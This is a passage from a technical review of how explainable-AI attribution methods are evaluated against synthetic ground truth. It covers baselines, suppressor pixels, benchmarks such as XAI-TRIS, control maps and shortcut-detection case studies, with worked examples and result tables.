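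The comparison partly supports the objection. On the conflict test, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on trained ones, even though the trained networks had not learned the rule perfectly. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, so fewer gradients are zero. The original failure was therefore large partly because of how they had wired the network. A hand-built network can reveal a weakness, but trained networks are needed to find out how often it matters.

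For images, XAI-Units trains networks to recognize shapes on textured backgrounds instead of building them by hand, and it scores attribution maps against a mask of the shape. When the background did not predict the label, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network and 68% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses more of the image. But the gap could equally come from the attribution method, because how a trained network uses the image is not known in advance. AttributionLab has hand-built image networks, but none is a transformer.

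### When either of two inputs is enough

Knowing every weight is still not enough to determine the correct attribution. For example, f(a, b) = max(a, b) outputs 1 when a = b = 1. Setting either input alone to its baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both are set to 0.

| Rule | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from the full set | 0 | 0 |
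| Add one input to the baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest set that keeps the output at 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

The Shapley values come from the two possible orders of the inputs. Whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each input gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other.

Two tests that Sarpong and Commey describe also give conflicting results here. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls after removing the top features, and sufficiency measures how far it falls after keeping only those features. With a as the top feature, both drops are 0, so a explains nothing by the first test and everything by the second. A cat's two ears in a photograph could be related in the same way, and a yes-or-no mask would mark both without showing that either is enough on its own.

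Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied such relations in 21 small datasets. Each example is a short row of inputs, and logical rules determine the label. AND is true if all its inputs are true, OR if at least one is, and XOR, as they define it, if exactly one is. For an OR with inputs true, true and false, either of the first two inputs is enough to establish the label, and the largest set of relevant inputs contains both. When an AND is true, every input is necessary.

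The rows also contain inputs that never affect the label. Under one of the main scores, a method fails on a row if it ranks an irrelevant input as high as or higher than one needed for the label. The researchers tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on networks with 100% accuracy. Integrated Gradients did best, failing on 25% of the rows, while Grad-CAM failed on 49%. Many methods did worse when several inputs were needed together, but Grad-CAM did worse when inputs could replace one another.

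XOR was difficult for all the methods. Suppose two inputs are both 1 and the baseline is 0. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as if the function ignored both. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore argue for scores that also cover pairs of inputs. One such score would be f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = −2, which is nonzero because the inputs interact.

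The failure rates may be somewhat too high. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can label every possible row correctly while an irrelevant input still slightly shifts its class score. Some attribution on irrelevant inputs may therefore be correct.

### The choice of baseline

The answers for max(a, b) also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output is already 1, and both inputs get a Shapley value of 0.

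Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, review studies of brain scans, climate data and photographs in which the attributions changed with the baseline. They argue that a baseline should be neutral for the network, so it should lie on the decision boundary, where competing classes get equal scores. A black image may look neutral to a person but be far from that boundary. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and picks one for each input.

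This rules out many baselines but leaves more than one. Suppose the class score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, the boundary is where the score is 0, and the input is (2, 2). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the boundary. Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂ with (1, 0) as the baseline, and 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with (0, 1). The attributions still depend on the rule for choosing among boundary points.

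Another approach replaces a removed feature with values drawn from the data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, built datasets with known distributions so that they could calculate the resulting Shapley values exactly. They describe two ways to draw the replacement values, one that takes the remaining features into account and one that ignores them.

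Suppose a network outputs x₁ and never uses x₂, but x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in this example both are 1. The average output is ½, so the attributions must add up to the remaining ½. If the attribution method draws values for an unknown feature without regard to the other feature, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. If it takes the other feature into account, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so each gets ¼. Liu and colleagues recommend the first approach for explaining what a model did, such as why it refused a loan, and the second for learning about the data. The first is clearly better for checking which features the network relies on, because changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

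### When a missing box decides the label

When a SMERF image has the label 0 only because the large box is missing, the mask is empty, so every map has a mass accuracy of 0. But the box's absence gives the network evidence for the label. This evidence covers practically the whole image, since a 10-by-10 box has 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible positions in a 64-by-64 image.

The same gap can occur when the mask is not empty. Under another rule, an image with the small box but no large box has the label 0. The mask marks only the small box, although the absence of the large box is just as necessary for the label.

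When an image lacks the box, what an attribution map can show again depends on the baseline. If the baseline also lacks the box, there is no difference to explain. If the baseline has a box in the top-left corner, the attribution can fall on that empty corner of the image, even though the box could just as well have been somewhere else.

*What is Missing?* (2026) explains why ordinary maps seldom reveal such evidence. If the absence of something supports a class, images of that class usually don't contain it, so it has no pixels to receive attribution. The paper proposes computing the map for that class on images of other classes. In SMERF, one would compute the map for label 0 on an image that contains the large box, and the box should get negative attribution. This can reveal what the network checks for, but it requires a different image from the one the user asked about.

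XAI-Units has a test for features for which a value of zero is meaningful. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0 and write that such a feature should ideally get a non-zero attribution. But their formula for the true attribution compares the feature's value with a baseline of 0, so a feature that is 0 gets a true attribution of 0. A method can therefore pass the test perfectly while attributing nothing to the zero.

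### Exact values instead of a mask

A mask also cannot show that one object matters more than another. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, therefore assign each kind of object a number. Their AIXI-Shape images contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses. In one task, the network has to predict

y = 0.55 · g₁ + 0.27 · g₂ + 0.18 · g₃

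where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the numbers of each shape, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image with two circles and one square has y = 0.55 + 0.135 = 0.685. The true map gives circles more than twice the value of squares. A map that marked all shapes equally would be wrong, although it would get a perfect mass accuracy against a mask of the shapes.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a network that predicts y accurately must have learned these weights. They checked this with a version of LIME that hides every combination of the shapes in an image, up to 64 combinations. They then compared LIME's maps with the true maps by measuring how much work it takes to turn one into the other, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1. The distance was below 0.09 for all the trained networks. This is good evidence that the networks treat whole shapes much as the formula does. It doesn't show which pixels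 of a circle they use, and the same true maps can't then be used to rate LIME, because LIME was used to check them.

The argument fails for their classification task, where the label is 1 if g₁ − 0.5 · g₂ is at least 0, and otherwise 0. With at most two shapes of each kind, the label is 0 only if the image has none of the first kind and at least one of the second. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would not change the label of any possible image. A perfectly accurate classifier could therefore have learned either weight, or neither, and the true map would still give the second shape a value of 0.5. Predicting y avoids this problem, because changing a shape's weight changes y for every image that contains the shape.

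## Pixels that help the network but carry no information about the label

Suppressors are pixels that are unrelated to the label but help a network by cancelling noise. They are hard to score even in a hand-built network, because people can agree on how the images were generated and on every weight, and still disagree about whether suppressors belong in the ground truth.

### A background pixel that cancels noise

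Suppose that the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and that an image has only two pixels, x₁ on the object and x₂ in the background:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Here n is noise that has nothing to do with the label, such as a change in the lighting that affects both pixels equally. Anyone who sees only x₂ has to guess the label. The object pixel is informative but unreliable. If n has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the sign of x₁ matches the label in 63% of images. A network that subtracts one pixel from the other is always right:

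f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = (y + n) − n = y

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from this example to analyze how attribution methods treat a suppressor. For y = 1 and n = 3, the pixels are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so gradient times input gives 4 and −3, and x₂ receives 3/7 of the absolute attribution. With the same noise and y = −1, the pixels are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the attributions are 2 and −3, and x₂'s share rises to 3/5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same attributions because f is linear.

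Noise is seldom identical in two pixels. If it has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the weights of the best classifier have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The weight on the background pixel is zero only if the noise in the two pixels is uncorrelated. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the background pixel's weight is −1.01 times the object pixel's, so a gradient map would show the background pixel as slightly more important.

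Deletion tests support such a map. In the simple example, setting x₂ to zero lowers the accuracy from 100% to 63%. Retraining the network without x₂ would not help, because no classifier can exceed 63% using x₁ alone. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the images and measures the loss of accuracy. These tests can't settle whether x₂ belongs in the ground truth, because they define a feature's importance by its effect on the network's performance.

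### Should the ground truth include it?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, say that for most purposes it should not. They want attribution methods to have the statistical association property, which means that a feature gets attribution only if it is associated with the label:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

where eⱼ is the attribution of feature j. By this standard, any attribution to x₂ is a false positive. The paper lists methods that violate it, including the gradient, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP.

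Their main argument is that people read attributions as if they had this property. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure relative to what is normal for a person's age, while age by itself is unrelated to the disease. A good classifier needs age to interpret the blood pressure. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject the classifier because they know it isn't.

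Hiring is a harder case. If a test score differs between two groups for reasons unrelated to job performance, a network may use group membership to subtract the difference. The attribution to group membership would look like evidence of discrimination, although the subtraction makes the prediction independent of the group.

The other answer is that a map should show what the network relies on, so x₂ belongs in it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this is right for most applications, because the aim there is to explain the model itself. They compare the two versions of Shapley values that Liu and colleagues also describe, one that ignores correlations between features and one that takes them into account. When they set each loan applicant's top-ranked features to the average, the classifier's predicted risk of default fell much further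 if the features were ranked by the version that ignores correlations. But in data where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, the other version's ranking recovered more of the 40. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two as controversial.

However, taking correlations into account does not prevent a pixel that has no association with the label from getting credit. For pixel values of 4 and 3 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 3, that version gives x₁ an attribution of 0.71 and x₂ 0.29. The background pixel, x₂, gets credit because it makes the label certain once x₁ is known.

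No attribution method can satisfy both the association property and the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must receive attribution. The inputs (4, 3) and (4, 5) differ only in x₂ and have outputs of 1 and −1. If one is the baseline for the other, x₂ must receive attribution, which the association property rules out.

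Haufe and colleagues also question whether a network "uses" a feature that it only cancels. A change in the lighting alters both pixels by the same amount, so the output stays the same. But editing x₂ alone does change the output. This can happen in practice, for example if a different lamp lights the background, so that the background noise has the same spread but is independent of the noise on the object. The accuracy of x₁ − x₂ then drops to 59%, which is worse than ignoring the background. A developer whose map left x₂ blank would have no warning of this.

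The ground truth should include x₂ if the explanation is for debugging, but not if it is for finding out what is related to a disease, because researchers could end up investigating a feature that has no connection with the disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a network uses, for example to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation serves all purposes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), defines importance both ways, then argues that a feature should have to be associated with the label to count as important.

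The association property also has a weakness, because it considers each feature separately. Let two features be 1 or −1 at random, and let the label be their product. Each feature alone is independent of the label, so the property would rule out attribution to either, although together they determine the label. Relaxing the rule to accept features that are informative in combination would also admit the suppressor, x₂. Excluding x₂ while keeping the two factors requires knowing how the data arose, specifically that the rule that sets the label uses both factors but not the noise.

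### Tetrominoes on noise

With synthetic images, researchers do know how the data arose. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark around the association property. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks, each with 40,000 images per type of background:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
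- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape weakens the noise underneath instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L appears anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two shapes differ in the same direction.

The backgrounds are white noise (every pixel varies independently), smoothed noise, or greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing creates potential suppressors because it correlates nearby pixels, so a pixel beside the shape is a good predictor of the noise under it. The filter has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which gives the noise at two points 10 pixels apart a correlation of about 0.78.

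The ground truth is the set of pixels covered by the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible shape positions, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. This avoids the empty masks that SMERF has when a missing box decides the label. In the XOR task, each pixel is lighter or darker equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues therefore also accept features that they tied to the label by construction.

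They use three scores. Two are rank accuracy and mass accuracy, computed from absolute attributions. The third is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the attribution until it matches the mask:

score = 1 − (average distance moved) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance is 89 pixels, so a map whose attribution must move 9 pixels on average scores about 0.90. Attribution just outside a shape lowers this score only slightly, but it counts as a full error in mass accuracy.

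Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four control maps that do not depend on the network: two edge filters, random values and the image itself. The networks were a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, most clearly in mass accuracy on the moving task. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly every method in the moving and XOR tasks. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which their inventors designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well in the linear task but poorly in most of the others.

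The shapes in these images have fairly sharp edges and the smoothed noise has none, so an edge filter finds the shape without any information about the network. The filter's lead over the other maps shows that edge detection is enough to get a good mask score on this data, but not that those maps misrepresent their networks.

The comparison between backgrounds also mixes a change in background with a change in the strength of the shapes, which Clark and colleagues adjusted so that the networks could learn each task. The table gives the shape strength, from 0 to 1, and the convolutional network's accuracy in percent.

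| Task | White noise: strength | White noise: accuracy | Smoothed noise: strength | Smoothed noise: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 90.1 | 0.02 | 99.9 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 100.0 | 0.04 | 98.5 |
| Moving | 0.575 | 100.0 | 0.375 | 100.0 |
| XOR | 0.10 | 100.0 | 0.10 | 100.0 |

In three of the tasks, the shapes were weaker on smoothed noise, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to suppressors. Still, the accuracies suggest that the networks used the smoothness. In the linear task, the network was almost perfect with a weaker shape, as one would expect if it could estimate the noise and subtract it. But it might have done this by comparing pixels within the shape, including its blurred edge. To test whether it needed the background, one could replace the noise outside the shape with unrelated noise and see whether the accuracy fell. If it did, some of the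 attribution that lowered the scores would accurately reflect what the network relied on.

### Removing suppressors from the map

Methods that aim for the association property have to remove attribution that other methods assign for good mathematical reasons. PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, does this in two steps. First, a method such as LIME approximates the network near one image by a weighted sum ỹ of the pixels. PatternLocal then goes to the training images near that one and measures how each pixel varies together with ỹ:

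aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. In the two-pixel example, ỹ equals y. With λ = 0, the object pixel gets 1. The background pixel gets 0 because n and y are independent.

Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label so that the map still depends on the network. But the method works only for a network that cancels the noise. Suppose a less capable network ignores x₂ and outputs x₁. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, Var(x₁) is 10 and Cov(x₂, x₁) is 9, so x₂ gets an attribution of 0.9. The network does not use x₂ and the label is not associated with it, so the attribution is wrong by both standards. Haufe and colleagues say that methods of this family have the association property only under certain conditions.

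The paper also gives a non-linear example with two signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. A perfect classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets a quarter of the attribution. PatternLocal attributes to the three inputs in the proportions 1, 2 and 0.

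The derivation assumes that the inputs are correlated near the image in the same way as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood they vary almost independently, so the formula gives the inputs the same proportions as the gradient does, including the quarter for x₃. The neighbourhood therefore must be wide enough to capture the correlations and narrow enough for a weighted sum to approximate the network.

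On XAI-TRIS with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving tasks. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran the XOR task on smaller images, keeping the strength of the shapes fixed while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal stayed stable, while every other method got worse. This is better evidence that correlated noise causes the drop than the original comparison, in which the strength of the shapes also changed.

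These conditions favour PatternLocal. The researchers chose its four settings by comparing its maps with the true masks on separate images, while the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had no settings to adjust. This tuning is not possible with an ordinary photograph collection, which has no such masks.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions, a dataset that Oliveira and colleagues introduced in 2024. The scans come from healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Each slice receives three to five lesions, and the network has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The measure of compactness is

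c = 4πA / p²

where A is the lesion's area and p its perimeter. A circle has a value of 1. Compact lesions have at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4, which is about the value of a strip six times as long as it is wide. The program that inserts the lesions also saves their masks.

The table gives results for a convolutional network with over 90% accuracy. The "Distance" column shows the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of absolute attribution inside the lesions. "Top only" keeps only attributions above 0.9 on a scale where the highest is 1.

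| Method | Distance, all | Inside lesions, all (%) | Distance, top only | Inside lesions, top only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1 | 0.102 | 17.3 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9 | 0.196 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 10.6 | 0.166 | 46.2 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 19.6 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4 | 0.185 | 0.0 |

PatternLocal improved on LIME, the method it builds on, in every column. But with all attributions included, it did worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge filter on both scores. It had the shortest distance only after the researchers discarded attributions below 0.9, and even then Integrated Gradients had far more of its attribution inside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look mainly at the strongest regions, and that Integrated Gradients was erratic because its few strong pixels were in the right place only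 about half the time. They also point out that PatternLocal and LIME worked with whole regions of similar pixels, which cannot follow a lesion's outline.

It is unclear how much suppression these scans contain. According to the paper's formula, a fully opaque lesion replaces the tissue underneath with a constant value, which leaves no noise there for the surrounding tissue to cancel. The surroundings may still matter because a network can judge a lesion's shape only from the contrast at its edge.

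### Removing correlations from the images

Suppressors exist only because pixels vary together, so another idea is to remove these correlations before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied four whitening transformations and the related procedure of partial regression to XAI-TRIS images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. They trained new networks on the transformed images and tested the same 16 attribution methods.

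On average over all methods and tasks, three of the five transformations raised the scores on smoothed noise almost to the level of those on white noise. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less. The gains also varied between attribution methods and between networks.

In theory, the methods rank differently. Clark and colleagues calculated the best linear classifier for two pixels with correlated noise. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features do not predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. They explain that this result does not extend to images with many pixels, where each new feature is a mixture of all the others.

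Suppose there are only two pixels, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where y is the label and x₂ is the suppressor. Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂, which equals y, so the network can predict the label from this feature alone. A map of the transformed features would mark only the first one, but even in this simple case the prediction still depends on both original pixels.

Sphering, one of the three more successful transformations, changes the features in another way. If the noise has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, sphering reduces the weight on the background pixel from 80% to 37% of the weight on the object pixel. However, the new background feature contains some of x₁, so it is associated with the label. Attribution to it would no longer violate the association property, although it would still fall on the background of the map. Higher scores after whitening may therefore be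 useful to someone who can retrain the network, but whitening does not correct the map of a network trained on the original images.

### A sound network that needs the background

Unlike shortcuts, such as labeling grass as "cow", suppressors undermine the mask argument even when the network has learned the task properly. For example, if a network uses the background to correct for the lighting, its correct attribution map may extend beyond the object.

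Suppose a network has to tell white balls from grey ones. White balls reflect 80% of the light and grey ones 40%, and the light has a strength of 1 or 0.5, regardless of the ball's colour. A ball with a brightness of 0.4 could be grey in strong light or white in weak light. The floor reflects 50% of the light, so its brightness is 0.5 or 0.25. Dividing the ball's brightness by the floor's gives 1.6 for every white ball and 0.8 for every grey one. The floor's brightness alone carries no information about the ball's colour, but no network could reach perfect accuracy without it.

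The pixels of an object in front of the target can also help the network without carrying information about the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, mention a see-through watermark that is equally common in both classes. A good network may need to recognize the watermark to remove its effect on the animal underneath. The pixels around the darkened centre of Zhou and colleagues' photographs are another example of such pixels.

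Localization scores treat such pixels inconsistently. In the two-pixel example with y = 1 and n = 3, the attributions are 4 on the object and −3 on the background, so dropping negative values gives a mass accuracy of 1. With n = −3, the pixel values are −2 and −3 and the attributions are −2 and 3, so the same rule gives a mass accuracy of 0, even though the label and the network's calculation are unchanged. Taking absolute values instead gives scores of 0.57 and 0.40.

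Swapping backgrounds can reveal a suppressor, but only with the right comparison. Both of Xiao and colleagues' pasted versions break the link between the object's lighting and that of its surroundings, so the difference between them mostly reflects evidence about the class. Any loss from missing suppressors would be part of the drop from the original photographs to the version with same-class backgrounds, but damage from pasting also contributes to that drop.

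Researchers can test this more cleanly with rendered scenes by keeping the object's pixels and re-rendering the background under different light. If the background alone predicts the label no better than chance, but this change lowers the network's accuracy, the network probably uses the background as a suppressor.

Researchers could also divide the image into three regions instead of two: the informative pixels, any other pixels that could help cancel noise, and the rest, where attribution is an error by either definition. On white noise the second region is empty, so the two ground truths coincide. On XAI-TRIS's smoothed noise it would cover much of the image, since the correlation drops below 0.02 only at a distance of about 40 pixels. A score for debugging could leave the second region out unless an intervention had shown which of its pixels the network uses. A score for scientific discovery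 would count any attribution there as a mistake.

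## Maps that score well without depending on the network

Suppressors can lower the score of a correct map, but a map can also score well even if it has nothing to do with the network. Photographers usually make their subject large and place it near the middle, objects tend to have more sharp edges than their surroundings, and planted marks are often conspicuous. Researchers therefore need control maps made without the network, such as a dot in the centre, random values or the output of an edge filter. An attribution method's score means little without the scores of these maps on the same images.

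### Pointing at the centre

In the original 2016 pointing game, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC07 but 27.7% on COCO. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC07 and masks for COCO, which probably explains part of the gap. COCO also has many small objects.

The other scores should therefore be compared with the centre's score on the same dataset. With GoogleNet, the gradient scored much higher on VOC07 than on COCO, but it beat the centre by less, 9.8 points compared with 14.9. With CNN-S, LRP scored 68.1% on VOC07, slightly below the centre, and 32.5% on COCO, above the centre.

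The floor can be just as high in recent work. In the August 2026 comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, a random point scored about 0.61 in the pointing game, which is close to the boxes' average share of the image, as expected. The centre would probably score considerably higher, because any box that covers more than half of the image must be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the image, and so must contain the centre.

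Trędowicz and colleagues found that a fixed central map also got substantial localization scores in video. All the attribution methods they tested passed a weight-scrambling test, so the methods' maps depended on the network, but that alone does not show that their localization scores came from the network.

### The same method on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues also found that localization depends heavily on the type of network. The table gives pointing scores for four of their 13 methods and, in the last column, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy. "Attention" is the step in which a transformer's patches exchange information.

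| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention across the whole image) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a reduced grid) | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
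| MaxViT-S (windows and a sparse grid) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT (part convolutional) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Random control | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Eight of the eleven methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on it. The gradient was close to the random point on four of the transformers. Grad-CAM did well on most networks but fell below the random point on EfficientViT-B2, and Grad-CAM++ fell below it on three networks.

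EfficientViT uses linear attention, which exchanges information across the whole image with less computation than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this spreads information so evenly over the final layer that Grad-CAM's peak ends up in the wrong place. In 20 images, the activity in that layer varied about half as much from place to place as it did in Swin. SmoothGrad still hit the box in 92% of images on both versions of EfficientViT, which fits with the problem being specific to Grad-CAM. But the eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences.

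The methods' rankings on different networks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17. A good score on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that a method will localize well on another type of network. The rankings also depend on the choice of score. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks when measured by mass accuracy.

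### When an edge filter wins

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews and asked whether attribution maps could serve as evidence for its verdicts. For one test, they used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted or repainted something. The mask was the region the tool had been asked to change.

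They also ran a deletion test. The last column gives the average fall in the detector's score minus the fall for a random map.

| Map | Pointing | Mass accuracy | Deletion, advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.037 |
| Edge filter | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.119 |
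| Grad-CAM++ | 0.205 | 0.161 | −0.002 |

The edge filter won the pointing game, ahead of occlusion, which was the best attribution method with a usable map for every photograph. RISE nominally scored 0.800, but its maps contained positive attribution for only five photographs.

In the deletion test, neither the centre nor the edge filter reliably beat the random map. Twelve of the fifteen attribution methods did, including Integrated Gradients, which did far worse than both controls at pointing. Its map may still be correct despite the low pointing score, because a detector can use faint traces spread over the whole photograph. The masks were also inexact. In the full set of 368 edited photographs, a median of 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask.

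The deletion results are also limited because the detector recognized only 75 of the 200 photographs as AI-made, and deleted regions were replaced only with blur. With an earlier detector, using an average colour instead of blur reversed the sign of the advantage for one family of methods. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so its output varied too little to give a map much to explain, and no map beat the random one.

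How hard a control is to beat depends on the size of the objects and how sharp their borders are. Kuturin and colleagues scored how well each map ranked the edited pixels above the others. On the eight largest edits, a map of the image centre scored 0.925 and their own best map scored 0.743. On the 58 small edits, their map scored 0.336 and the centre map 0.290. Edge filters need visible edges, and Gjølbye and colleagues show artificial brain lesions with soft borders on which such filters fail. A benchmark should therefore include several controls and compare each method with the strongest one.

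Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose replacing the random control with the map itself in reverse order, so that the pixel with the highest attribution gets the lowest. If q is any quality score, their measure is

gap = q(map) − q(reversed map)

Comparing a map with its reverse is a more efficient way to judge how it compares with other possible maps for the same image. For mass and rank accuracy, however, the gain in reliability was not statistically significant. Reversal also cannot detect a bias towards the centre. If the object fills the central quarter of an image and a fixed map puts all its attribution there, the map has a mass accuracy of 1 and its reverse has 0. This is the largest possible gap, even though the map was made without a network.

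### The tag on the horse photographs

Planted features and real shortcuts raise the same problem, because the feature may stand out in the image whether or not the network uses it. In a well-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*) examined a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarizing the patterns in an image. On some horse photographs, LRP put most of the attribution in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in VOC07 had such a tag.

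People often cite this as proof that LRP reveals shortcuts, but the researchers also tested the classifier on edited images. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered its score for "horse", and adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the decision of a neural network whose LRP map marked the horse and rider.

These tests are good evidence that the first classifier used the tag. They are much weaker evidence that LRP generally does not highlight a conspicuous tag when a network ignores it, because the comparison used two very different models and few examples.

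The same study found another shortcut by grouping similar LRP maps. The neural network recognized some aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make the photographs square. People had missed this when they inspected the maps one by one. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, so here too an intervention confirmed the shortcut.

### The same watermark, three kinds of training

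In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested in February 2026 whether a watermark gets attribution because a network has learned to use it. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and prepared three versions of the data:

- Tied: a see-through watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: the watermark appears on half of each.
- Absent: there is no watermark.

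They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

| Training data | Tested on tied | Tested on balanced | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on tied data used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label. They still reached 0.86 on photographs without watermarks, so they had also learned to recognize the animals.

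The researchers then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They compared attribution on the watermark with the average for the whole image:

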